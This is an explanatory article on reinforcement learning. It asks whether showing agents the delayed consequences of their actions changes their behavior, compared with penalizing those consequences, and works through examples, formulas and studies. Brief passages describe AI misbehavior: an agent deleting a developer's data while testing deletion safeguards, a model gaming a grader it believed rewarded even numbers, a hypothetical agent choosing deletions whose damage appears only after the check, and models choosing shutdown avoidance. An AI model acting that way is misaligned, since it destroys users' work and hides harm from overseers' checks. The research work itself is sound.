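# Showing AI agents the long-term consequences of their actions versus changing their rewards

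## Two ways a consequence can reach an agent

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as moving a robot arm, playing a video game or running commands on a computer. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and training makes the ones that lead to higher numerical scores more likely. Some effects of those actions appear where the agent cannot see them, or too late to count towards the score. To get the agent to take such an effect into account, a designer can add information about it to what the agent sees or change the score.

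### Observation, action and reward

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard picture in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives some representation of the state of its environment, $S_t$, and chooses an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, and finds itself in a new state, $S_{t+1}$. One game, or one attempt at a task, makes up an episode. Training aims to raise the expected return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards up to the last step, $T$:

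$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

An agent's observation is everything it receives as input before it chooses an action. For an agent built on a language model, that input is text. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which presents a system for training such agents, defines the observations as all possible inputs to the model, and a single action as all the text the model produces in one call. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the settings in which these agents train, describes the output of a piece of code and the contents of a web page as typical observations. A layer of ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the model's commands and determines which results the model reads, so the designer controls much of the observation.

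The reward is the number that a training process uses to make some behavior more likely. The agent need not see it. In their opening chapter, *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto distinguish the reward from the policy, which is the rule for choosing actions based on what the agent perceives. The policy alone is enough to determine behavior, while the reward is the main basis for changing the policy. So once training stops, a designer can switch off the reward and the agent will keep acting as before. A change in what the agent observes, however, can alter its next action.

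Observations also shape what the agent learns, because it receives them during training. Some agents plan ahead using a learned estimate of the reward each time they make a decision. That estimate is part of the agent and can be inaccurate. If the actual score appears on the agent's screen, it is an observation, regardless of how the training process uses the same number.

### The agent that clears disk space

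Suppose a company asks an agent to free space on a server whose disk is nearly full. On Monday the agent lists the largest folders, finds 300 gigabytes of files that nobody has opened for weeks, deletes them and finishes within a minute. An automatic check confirms that the disk has room, and the run earns a reward of 1. On Friday the monthly billing program crashes because it needs those files.

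The crash is a delayed effect, a result of an action that appears only after later steps. The loss of the billing files is a side effect, a change the agent causes that its task did not require. The best-known example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way.

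The agent also didn't know on Monday that the billing program reads this folder once a month. The folder listing showed names, sizes and dates, but not which programs depend on each folder. Facts that affect what happens next but are missing from the observation are called hidden state. Under Sutton and Barto's formal definition, a state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, and few real observations include that much. Researchers therefore usually describe the tasks of language-model agents as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the environment has a full state and the agent receives only an observation that depends on it.

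Delayed effects and side effects often occur together, but not always. If the agent clears a log file but leaves the faulty program that fills it running, the disk will be full again by Friday. That effect is delayed, but it isn't a side effect because it concerns the task itself. A side effect can also be immediate. Tom's Hardware reported an example in August 2026 in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, had asked one of Anthropic's Claude models for a script to clean up the temporary files that AI agents leave behind. A test of the script's safeguards deleted his whole data folder, which held 700 gigabytes and included a week of work.

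Training often fails to correct the disk-clearing agent because the reward arrives before the damage. *ProgAgent* (2026), a method for training agents to use software tools, uses an automatic checker that examines the state at the end of the episode and returns 0 or 1. A crash four days later would not affect that reward. A longer episode could include the crash, but might give it little weight. Many training methods multiply a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 10 points that arrives 500 steps later counts for about 0.07 of a point at the moment of the decision.

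In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built this gap between reward and intention into a set of small test worlds. Each world has a reward function, which the agent learns from, and a performance function, which scores how well the agent does what the designers want and is hidden from the agent. In the worlds where the two functions differ, including one about side effects, two standard learning algorithms learned to earn high reward but scored poorly on the performance function. Leike and colleagues expected this because neither algorithm has a way to handle goals that the reward leaves out.

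### A report in the input, or a deduction from the reward

The first remedy for the disk-clearing agent is to show it the consequence. After the crash, the scaffold can add a line to the text the agent reads before its next cleanup, saying that the billing program failed on Friday because Monday's cleanup had removed its files. Or, before any crash, the scaffold can attach a note to every folder listing which scheduled programs read it and when they next run. Neither change requires new training, so a company could make either one to an agent already in use.

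Whether the agent then acts differently depends on its policy. An agent that has learned only from a reward for free space may have no use for the note, because nothing in its training made crashes matter. Amodei and colleagues attribute the broken vase to the same problem. They write that an objective concerning one aspect of the environment may amount to indifference about all the others, and that the agent may then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. Seeing the vase more clearly would not stop such an agent from breaking it.

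The second remedy makes the crash count. The designer waits until Friday, traces the failure to the run that caused it, and subtracts something from that run's reward before training on it. A small calculation shows what this does. One widely used method for training language-model agents, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt the same task several times. As Li and colleagues set it out, each attempt $i$ then receives an advantage, which is (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero)

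$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the text of an attempt with a positive advantage more likely, and that of an attempt with a negative advantage less likely. Here are four invented attempts at the disk job, scored first on free space alone and then with 2 points off for a crash.

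| Attempt | Result on Friday | Reward | Advantage | Reward after deduction | Advantage after deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the billing files | Billing program crashes | 1 | +0.58 | −1 | −1.51 |
| Clears temporary files | Nothing breaks | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Removes old installers | Nothing breaks | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Frees too little space | Nothing breaks | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.30 |

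The deduction makes training discourage the destructive attempt most, instead of encouraging it exactly as much as the two harmless ones.

The deduction has costs of its own. Somebody has to wait for the late effect, or simulate it, and has to attribute it correctly. Somebody also has to have thought of it. Amodei and colleagues point out that a designer who worries about the vase can always penalize breaking it, but a real room holds many kinds of "vase", and it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every possible disruption. (Researchers have tried to get around this with general measures of how much an agent changes its surroundings.)

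The deduction is also limited because it doesn't change what the agent observes, which is still only names, sizes and dates. The most the agent can learn is to avoid visible features that went along with crashes in training, such as the word "billing" in a folder's name. If no visible feature separates the needed files from the useless ones, it can at best learn to delete less.

This is the main reason to combine the two. If the designer shows the agent a list of the programs that read each folder and also deducts points for crashes, the deduction encourages the agent to use the list during training, and the list lets the agent tell one folder from another.

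### What a language model brings with it

So far we have assumed an agent with no prior training. A small agent that learns a video game from scratch begins with random behavior and gets any preferences it develops from the game's rewards. A language model has already learned from an enormous body of text, and usually from further training as an assistant, before anyone asks it to clear a disk. It therefore already has dispositions, which may well include avoiding damage to other people's billing programs. If so, the line about Friday's crash might be enough to change what it does, without any change to its rewards.

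In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give controlled evidence that such dispositions exist and last. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the material about AI systems in the training text. They then tested the models in short scenarios that each offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, at about 1% of the training text, lowered this to 9%. All the models then went through identical assistant training, and the gap remained, at 34% against 9%, when they were given a standard prompt asking for good conduct.

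However, the dispositions did not carry through the assistant training in a simple way. After that training, a model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text. The scenarios were also single questions with two possible answers, which is quite different from a long task in which an agent can use a delete command.

Later reinforcement learning can give a model a different disposition. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had undergone extensive capability training. A user asked it for a random odd number, while a seemingly stray block of data in its input indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. The paper also reports a more systematic test, which found that the behavior of OpenAI's o3 model followed its beliefs about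 the grader more closely as training went on. This test used versions of o3 saved at successive points of a training run without safety training.

This complicates the first remedy. A model might respond to the line about Friday's crash because it is disposed to avoid crashes, or because it takes the line as a hint that someone is now grading crashes. Its actions on Monday's server would look the same in either case.

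### Competence and goals in new situations

It helps, then, to define an agent's goal as what its choices bring about across varied situations. This definition leaves open what, if anything, the agent wants or experiences. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) use a definition of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the intended objective, the reward used in training, from the behavioral objective, the reward the agent appears to be optimizing when conditions change.

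A well-known example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent trained on levels where the only source of reward was a coin, always at the far right end. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles as skillfully as before and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It stayed competent in a situation unlike its training, which is capability generalization. But it used that competence for something other than the intended goal, which is goal misgeneralization. If the agent had got stuck or fallen into a pit instead, that would have been a failure of capability.

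The disk-clearing agent could fail in either way. Suppose it was trained with a deduction for crashes, on servers where the important files were always in a folder named "archive". On an unfamiliar operating system, it might type the wrong commands and free no space, which would be an obvious nuisance. On another company's server, it might free the space in seconds and leave "archive" untouched, but delete a live database stored somewhere else. There would be no sign of this problem in its training record, because sparing "archive" had always spared the files people needed.

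The deduction in this example was correct, but a good reward is not always enough. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a system can come to pursue an undesired goal even when its designers have specified the right one.

Better information about consequences does not guarantee good behavior either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world responds to its actions and another of what counts as reward. Improving the world model would probably reduce failures of competence. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently toward the wrong goal. A disk-clearing agent with an accurate forecast of crashes could use it to protect the billing run or to pick deletions whose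 damage will surface after the check.

A designer therefore needs to know which remedy or mixture of remedies produces goals that carry over to situations the training did not cover. Fewer crashes on familiar servers are weak evidence, because an agent could achieve that by sparing either needed files or folders named "archive". Stronger evidence comes from cases where the intended goal and its likely substitutes require different actions, and the agent is clearly able to take either. For example, the live database could be outside "archive", or the crash report could be missing while the agent could still discover the danger.

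## Deciding whether showing a consequence can change behavior

Before building a gauge or a side-effect report, a designer can usually work out whether it could change the agent's behavior. This depends on whether the effect it reports already matters to the agent, either through the reward in its current training or through something it learned earlier.

### Three cases

Sometimes the effect already lowers the agent's later reward, but the agent can't see it coming. Suppose the disk-clearing agent works in episodes of a week and earns reward for free space every day. If it leaves the faulty logging program running, it loses reward on the following days. Telling it which program writes to the log can help, because information is all it lacks. (Psychologists have put people in a similar position, giving some of them a cue to the hidden state.)

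Some consequences, such as Friday's billing crash, don't affect the reward at all. Even a perfect forecast of the crash wouldn't change which policy is optimal, since the policy that earns the most reward without the forecast still earns the most with it. An agent might respond to the forecast by accident, or when two actions earn exactly the same reward, but nothing in its training pushes the response in the right direction.

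Sometimes an agent already tends to avoid causing an effect because of its earlier training. Showing it that its actions would cause that effect may then change its behavior without a new reward. This might work for a language model, but only experiments can show how reliably.

In all three cases the agent does damage that it doesn't see. Showing the agent this damage won't change its behavior if the damage never affects its reward and the agent wasn't already disposed to avoid it.

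### A machine that wears out

An invented example shows how much each remedy can help. An agent runs someone else's machine, and at each step it works either quickly or carefully. Quick work pays 5 and raises the machine's wear by 1, up to a maximum of 4. Careful work pays 3 and lowers the wear by 1, down to a minimum of 0. Each unit of wear costs the owner 1 per step and the agent nothing. The designer judges a policy by its average pay minus wear per step over the long run. The agent has no memory, so its choice can depend only on what it observes at that moment.

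The designer can add a gauge that shows the current wear. The gauge is an impact indicator, a number or message in the observation that reports an effect of the agent's actions. The designer can also subtract the wear from the reward at every step. This is an impact penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to a measured side effect.

Without the penalty, quick work gets 2 more reward than careful work at every level of wear, and wear never reduces the reward, so the agent does best by always working quickly. Wear reaches 4 within four steps and stays there, so this design scores 5 − 4 = 1. Adding the gauge doesn't change this calculation at any reading, so the score is still 1.

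With the penalty but no gauge, the agent has to treat every moment alike. Always working quickly still scores 1, and always working carefully scores 3. The agent can do slightly better by choosing at random. If it works quickly with probability $p$, its average pay is $5p + 3(1-p) = 3 + 2p$. To find the average wear, let $\pi_w$ be the share of time that the machine spends at wear $w$. In the long run the machine must go from $w$ to $w+1$ as often as it comes back, so

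$$\pi_w\, p = \pi_{w+1}(1-p)$$

Each level is therefore $\rho = p/(1-p)$ times as common as the level below it, and the score is

$$J(p) = 3 + 2p - \frac{\rho + 2\rho^2 + 3\rho^3 + 4\rho^4}{1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \rho^3 + \rho^4}$$

At $p = 0.15$, the average pay is 3.30, the average wear is 0.21 and the score is 3.09, which is about the best the agent can do. When $p$ is this small, the machine spends less than a thousandth of its time at wear 4, so the maximum barely affects the average wear, which is approximately $p/(1-2p)$. The score peaks where a small increase in $p$ adds as much wear as pay. This happens when $1/(1-2p)^2 = 2$, which gives $p \approx 0.146$.

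Choosing at random, as in the machine example, is typical of agents that can't see the state. According to Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, an agent that observes the full state of a finite environment always has a best policy that needs neither memory nor randomness, but when part of the state is hidden, the best policy without memory is generally random. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains that randomness can, to a certain extent, simulate memory. In the machine example, it spreads out the quick steps so that a careful step usually follows each one. A designer may still not want randomness, because policies without it are particularly appealing where predictability and safety are essential, as *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) notes. Without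 randomness, memory or a gauge, the agent can only work carefully all the time and score 3.

With both the penalty and the gauge, the agent can work quickly at wear 0 and carefully otherwise. Wear then alternates between 0 and 1, so the pay averages 4, the wear averages 0.5 and the score is 3.5. No policy does better. Because wear moves at most one level at a time, any long run breaks up into three kinds of loop. Careful steps at wear 0 score 3 each, quick steps at wear 4 score 1 each, and a quick step up from $w$ followed by a careful step back down averages $(8 - w - (w+1))/2 = 3.5 - w$ per step. The highest of these scores is 3.5, from the pair that starts at $w = 0$.

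| Design | Best policy for the agent | Average pay | Average wear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, gauge hidden | Always quick | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| No penalty, gauge shown | Always quick | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Penalty, gauge hidden | Quick about 15% of the time | 3.30 | 0.21 | 3.09 |
| Penalty, gauge shown | Quick at wear 0, otherwise careful | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

So the gauge adds nothing without the penalty and about 0.41 per step with it. But the machine wears more with the gauge than without it (0.5 versus 0.21), because the agent uses the gauge to find moments when quick work causes little wear. This follows from the designer's choice to count pay and wear equally. A designer who cared only about the owner's machine would do better to leave the gauge out.

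### How much the effect must count

The penalty has to be large enough to change which action is best. Suppose the designer subtracts $\lambda$ times the wear from the reward. Always working quickly then earns the agent $5 - 4\lambda$ per step, alternating at the bottom earns $4 - \lambda/2$, and always working carefully earns 3. Alternating is best for any $\lambda$ between 2/7 and 2. Below 2/7, the agent works quickly at every reading of the gauge, even though wear lowers its reward.

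Within that range, the gauge protects against a penalty that is somewhat wrong. If the penalty is only half the true cost of wear, an agent with the gauge still alternates and scores 3.5 by the designer's standard. An agent without it works quickly about 28% of the time and scores about 2.97, slightly worse than always working carefully.

Discounting can also cancel a penalty. With a discount factor of 0.5, the full penalty and the gauge in view, always working quickly from an unworn start is worth

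$$5 + \frac{4}{2} + \frac{3}{4} + \frac{2}{8} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{32} + \dots = 8.125$$

and alternating is worth exactly 8. The agent ruins the machine because most of the wear arrives too late to matter to it. When a designer asks whether an effect lowers later reward, the answer therefore has to take the discount into account.

The same reasoning gives a rough model of an agent that already cares about wear. If earlier training left the agent acting as though each unit of wear reduced its reward by $\lambda$, a gauge could change its behavior without any penalty if $\lambda$ was above 2/7. A smaller $\lambda$ would have no effect on its choices. Real language models don't maximize a simple sum like this, but the example suggests why an agent that says it dislikes damage might still ignore a report of it when the reward for quick work is high.

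### When memory does the same job

An agent that remembers its last action can reach 3.5 without a gauge, so the gauge here only substitutes for that memory. If the machine starts unworn, the agent works quickly, then carefully, then quickly again, and the wear alternates between 0 and 1 as before.

Strict alternation, however, preserves whatever wear the machine had at the start. An agent that begins with a quick step on a machine at wear 2 will keep the wear between 2 and 3 and score 1.5. It can fix this by taking an extra careful step after one careful step in twenty, which gradually lowers the wear from any starting level and gives a long-run score of about 3.49.

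*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) shows how much an agent can gain in a harder problem by varying its rule in a repeating cycle. The agent moves along a row of numbered cells and sees only whether its cell is odd or even. In each cell, one of two actions earns 1 and moves it forward, while the other loses 1 and sends it back to the start. An agent that works out its position from its past actions never makes a mistake and earns a discounted total of 10. The best fixed rule based on odd and even earns only 4.02. Letting the rule vary in a repeating cycle of three steps raises the total to 7.48, and a cycle of nine raises it to 9.61. Longer cycles aren't always better, since a cycle of four earns only 6.18. Displaying the cell number would also make the full 10 possible, but an agent that can track its position from memory wouldn't need the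 display.

Most language-model agents have some memory, since earlier commands and results usually remain in their input. A gauge helps them most when it shows something they couldn't work out from that record, such as wear that built up before they started or damage from another program.

### A test for a single decision

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives a general version of the test. The designer draws a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences, and marks which variables are the agent's decision and reward. Arrows into the decision come from whatever the agent observes. An observation is material if removing its arrow into the decision would lower the maximum reward the agent can attain. To judge a proposed display, the designer adds an arrow from it to the decision and checks whether it is material.

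Everitt and colleagues prove that a designer can often rule out a display from the shape of the diagram alone. If, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, the new variable carries no information about any part of the reward that the decision influences, the display has no value, whatever the numbers are. If it does carry such information, the display would be valuable for some numbers, but the designer can't tell from the diagram whether the actual numbers are among them. With a wear penalty below 2/7, for example, they aren't.

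In one example, an invented university predicts applicants' grades. An applicant's race affects which high school they attend, the school affects their education, and their education affects their grades. Gender affects none of these. Seeing the high school helps a predictor, but seeing gender does not. Seeing race doesn't help a predictor that already sees the high school, but it would help if the university hid the high school from the predictor.

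The value of a display therefore depends on what else the agent observes, and an effect that never changes the reward can still matter as a clue. Suppose the disk-clearing agent sees a note that the billing program reads a certain folder every month. The agent might also infer that the program is about to write new files there. If those files could fill the disk before the next check, the note would be useful to the agent for reasons unrelated to protecting the billing run.

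The test covers one decision at a time, although choosing a whole policy can count as one decision. It also applies only to variables that the decision doesn't influence, because an agent can't observe the result of an action before choosing it. A gauge reports the results of earlier actions, and a forecast is calculated from the present state. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an earlier paper on the same method, warns that if a hidden variable would be useful to the agent, the agent may partly infer it from what it does see.

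In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) present a theory that covers sequences of decisions. They measure information by the ratio of the best expected payoff with it to the best without it, and look for the payoffs that maximize this ratio. In one example, a used car on sale at a fixed price is equally likely to be good or bad. The buyer gains 1 from buying a good car or refusing a bad one, and nothing otherwise. The buyer's best average payoff is 1/2 without an inspection and 1 with one. The ratio of 2 is the largest that any payoffs could produce in this situation. If the buyer is replaced by an agent on commission who gains 1 from any purchase, the ratio falls to 1, even though the inspection reveals just as much.

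More memory never lowers the best payoff a single decision maker can get, though Berker and colleagues note that it can in a two-player game. Their results assume that the decision maker never faces two situations it can't tell apart in the same run. The memoryless machine agent without a gauge can't tell any step from another, so their results don't cover it directly.

### Putting the running cost into the state

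Designers often want a limit on harm instead of a penalty for it, such as at most two units of damage per job. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes its reward while keeping total harm, which is measured separately, within the limit. A common technique, state augmentation, adds a running quantity, such as the harm so far, to what the agent observes.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, change the observation and the reward together. At each step the agent sees the ordinary state $s_t$ and the accumulated cost $c_t$. While the total is within the maximum, $c_{\max}$, the reward is unchanged. On the step that breaks the limit, the agent loses $\lambda$ times the whole cost accumulated up to and including that step. After that it loses $\lambda$ times each further cost.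 Jiang and colleagues also divide every deduction by $\gamma^t$, which exactly cancels the discounting, so a late violation hurts as much as an early one. If $D$ is the total cost of a run, the run is worth

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t) \quad \text{if } D \le c_{\max}, \qquad \sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda D \quad \text{if } D > c_{\max}$$

Their Proposition 3.1 covers the case where the agent is shown the cost but faces no penalty. If $\lambda = 0$, the problem with the cost on display is equivalent to the original problem with no limit. The result is quite obvious, as they say, but it holds for every task of this kind, even when the display is perfectly accurate. An infinite $\lambda$ makes the agent avoid every run that would break the limit, provided that some policy can. They also derive a finite value of $\lambda$ above which the average cost is sure to stay within the limit.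 This value grows with the reward that the agent must give up to never break the limit.

The display matters here because the right action depends on how much of the limit the agent has already used. In Jiang and colleagues' grid-world experiment, the agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid containing 18 pits. It earns 100 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. Each pit adds between 1 and 1.5 to a separate total, which must not exceed 2 on average. The short route is full of pits. An agent that sees only its position can't tell whether it has used up its limit, and Jiang and colleagues point out that a policy that ignores the past can't in general be optimal when the limit must hold on every run.

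They also tried to separate the effects of the two changes by comparing three versions of soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm: the original, one with the running cost added to the state, and one with both the running cost and the penalty. In the grid world, only the version with both performed well and kept to the limit. The other task was driving on a simulated four-lane highway, with a limit on how long the car could exceed a certain speed in the rightmost lane. There, the version with only the running cost added learned a safe but overly cautious policy, and adding the penalty corrected the excess caution.

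The highway result doesn't contradict Proposition 3.1, because the version without the penalty had more than a display. It also estimated the future cost of each action and chose only among those whose estimated total stayed within the limit. If no action qualified, it took the one with the lowest estimated future cost. Because the designers built the limit into how the agent chose actions, the experiment doesn't test a display on its own. It does show that a designer can make a cost affect an agent's choices by filtering the actions, without changing the reward, although even the filter was not enough in the grid world.

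Extra information can also make learning harder. A simpler algorithm from the same paper, which was also given the running cost and the penalty, failed to complete a task where a car had to merge into traffic. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of combinations of state and accumulated cost. The rule that information can't hurt a lone decision maker applies to the best possible policy, and a trained agent's policy may be far from the best.

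### When no fixed reward is enough

So far, a well-chosen penalty has accounted for most of the change in behavior. But *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which no fixed weighting of the rewards picks out the wanted behavior, even though the agent sees the full state.

An agent patrols three places. From the base, $R_0$, it must go to either $R_1$ or $R_2$. From either of those, it can stay or return to base. The designer wants it to spend at least a third of its time at $R_1$, at least a third at $R_2$, and as much of the rest as possible at the base. One good policy is to choose between the two available moves by coin toss every time, so that the agent spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

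Suppose we try to get this behavior with a reward of 1 per step at the base, $\lambda_1$ per step at $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ per step at $R_2$. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the other two places. If the weights differ and the larger is above 1, the agent goes to the place with the larger weight and never leaves. The only other case of interest is when both weights are exactly 1. Every place then gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including useless ones, and the reward doesn't help the agent find the wanted one.

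Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by letting the weights move and showing them to the agent. During training, the agent practices with many different values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. It sees the current values as part of its state, and the reward uses those same values. It thereby learns what to do under any weighting. Once it is at work, a simple rule updates each weight after every block of $T_0$ steps:

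$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\,(c_i - f_i)\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the share of time that the designer requires the agent to spend at place $i$, $f_i$ is the share it spent there in the latest block, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. When the agent has spent too little time at $R_1$, $\lambda_1$ climbs, so the weight reflects how far the agent has fallen behind. Once $\lambda_1$ passes 1 and exceeds $\lambda_2$, the agent settles at $R_1$. The shortfall then shrinks, $\lambda_1$ drops back below 1, and the agent leaves.

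In their simulation, the probability of staying at $R_1$ jumped between 0 and 1. Neither value meets the requirements by itself, but the average over time was exactly one third. They prove that, under fairly standard assumptions, the agent's long-run behavior meets every requirement with probability one and earns close to the best possible reward. The guarantee holds only while the weights keep updating. A designer who stopped the updates and kept the latest policy might be left with an agent that never leaves $R_1$.

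This is a limit on changing rewards, just as Proposition 3.1 is a limit on changing observations. It exists because a task with a fixed reward and a fully visible state always has at least one best policy that uses no randomness, whereas the patrol needs a mixture. The agent can produce the mixture by using a running quantity in its observation, but that quantity helps only because the training reward depends on it.

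Moving weights cause trouble of their own when an agent has to learn while it works, since each adjustment changes the reward that it is trying to maximize. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, avoid this in tasks that never end, where the designer cares about average reward and average cost per step. They add the accumulated violation, $z_t$, to the state and use one fixed formula for the reward:

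$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1})$$

The function $\Phi$ is zero while the agent is in credit, curves upward as a violation builds up, and becomes a straight line beyond a certain point. A further violation therefore brings no penalty to an agent with credit to spare and a larger one to an agent already in debt, but the penalty per step stays bounded. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate $\Phi$ terms cancel. If there is no violation at the start, the total over $T$ steps is the ordinary reward minus $\Phi(z_{T+1})$, a single penalty for the violation outstanding at the end.

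Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the reward lost while learning and the total violation grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the averages per step shrink towards zero. Earlier computationally efficient methods guaranteed only $T^{2/3}$ under the same broad assumptions. The result applies to environments with finitely many states, and the learner must know the reward and cost of each action in advance. Like Jiang and colleagues, Yu and colleagues change both the observation and the reward. An agent that couldn't see $z_t$ would find the same action penalized by different amounts at different times and couldn't tell why.

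### A short decision procedure

A designer can put the three cases to use in the following order.

1. Imagine two runs that differ only in the effect and in whatever follows from it. Would training score them differently by the end of the episode, after discounting?
2. If it would, find out whether the best action depends on a fact that the agent can't see, remember or infer. If so, show it that fact. If the best action is the same whatever the fact turns out to be, a display will do nothing, and the effect may need a different weight in the reward.
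3. If training would score the runs alike, ask whether the agent has earlier training that could make it avoid the effect. If it has, try the display first, because it is cheap. Give the agent the same job with reports of serious harm and with reports of none, and compare what it does.
4. If the agent has no such training, or its behavior doesn't change, make the effect count, through a penalty or a filter on its actions. Then return to step 2, since the agent may now have a use for information that was worthless to it before.
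5. If the requirement is a limit or a share of time, put the running total in the observation as well as in the reward.

The answer at step 1 is no for the disk-clearing agent and Friday's crash. Because the agent is a language model, the company should first add the note about which programs read each folder, and compare the agent's deletions with and without a warning in the note. If the agent keeps deleting files that the billing program needs, the company should keep the note and also deduct points for crashes.

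## Showing hidden state when delayed effects already count in the reward

Sometimes an agent's actions reduce its later reward, but the agent can't see the connection. Psychologists have put people in this position and fitted reinforcement-learning models to their choices. These experiments test fairly directly whether showing the hidden state helps.

### The Farming on Mars task

In the Farming on Mars task, a participant repeatedly chooses between two oxygen-producing robots, aiming to earn as many oxygen points as possible over several hundred choices. One robot always earns more points at the moment of choosing, but using it tends to lower what both robots earn later, while using the other tends to raise it. The instructions don't mention this.

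Otto and Love (2010), in *You don’t want to know what you’re missing*, used a version with plain buttons in place of robots. If $h$ is the number of times the participant chose the long-term option in the last ten choices, then, apart from a little random noise, the two options pay

$$\text{long-term: } 10 + 7h \qquad\qquad \text{short-term: } 30 + 7h$$

The short-term option always gives 20 more points immediately than the long-term option. But a long-term choice keeps $h$ higher by 1 for the next ten choices than a short-term choice would. This adds 7 points to each of those choices, or 70 in all, for a net gain of 50. Someone who always takes the long-term option eventually earns 80 points per choice, while someone who never does earns 30. The long-term option is best at any value of $h$, except on the last three choices.

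Finding this out takes persistence. A participant who has settled on the short-term option and then switches earns 10, 17 and 24 on the next three choices, all less than the usual 30. The fourth choice earns 31, but the total doesn't exceed what staying with the short-term option would have earned until the seventh choice.

So a low share of long-term choices doesn't prove that people are impatient. *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (2026) makes this point about the Harvard game, a related task. Even ideal statistical learners with perfect memory often need thousands of trials to find the best strategy in that game, whereas Otto and Love's participants had 250 trials in theirs.

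### Lights that show the state

In *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, Gureckis and Love (2009) added a row of ten indicator lights to the screen. Which light was on depended on the participant's recent choices, which also determined how much reward both robots currently gave. People whose lights matched the state of the task learned the best strategy more successfully than people without lights. The lights helped more when people could easily apply what they had learned in one state to the next.

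Gureckis and Love suggested that the lights help people for the same reason that a good description of the state helps Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Q-learning keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After earning $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

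The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Without lights, every trial looks the same, so the learner treats $s$ and $s'$ as the same state. The term for the future is then equal after either choice, so the learner compares only the immediate payoffs, which are higher for the short-term robot.

With lights, the learner can find out that some positions are worth more than others. In Otto and Love's version of the payoffs, being one position further along would add only 7 points to each later choice, so it takes three later choices to make up for the 20 points lost by choosing the long-term option. Each update passes some of a position's value back to the position before it, so after enough practice the estimate for the long-term option can exceed the estimate for the short-term one. The learner must also give enough weight to later rewards.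 With a discount factor below about 0.75, the short-term option is better with or without lights.

The lights help people discover a strategy that they could have followed without them. The best choice is nearly always the same whichever light is on, so an agent that already knew the payoff rule wouldn't need the lights, and apart from the noise it could work out the state from the payoffs anyway. For such an agent, the lights fail Everitt and colleagues' test, which is whether an observation can raise the best attainable reward. The rule that a display does nothing when the best action never varies therefore applies to agents that have finished learning, and a designer shouldn't use it to rule out a display during training.

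### How good the lights have to be

Zaval and Gureckis (2010), in *The Impact of Perceptual Aliasing on Exploration and Learning*, varied the number of lights. Perceptual aliasing means that different states look the same. In this version, the payoffs depended on the last nine choices, which gave ten possible states. Zaval and Gureckis analyzed 500 choices from each of 180 students, who saw ten, five, two or no lights. Nobody told the students what the lights meant.

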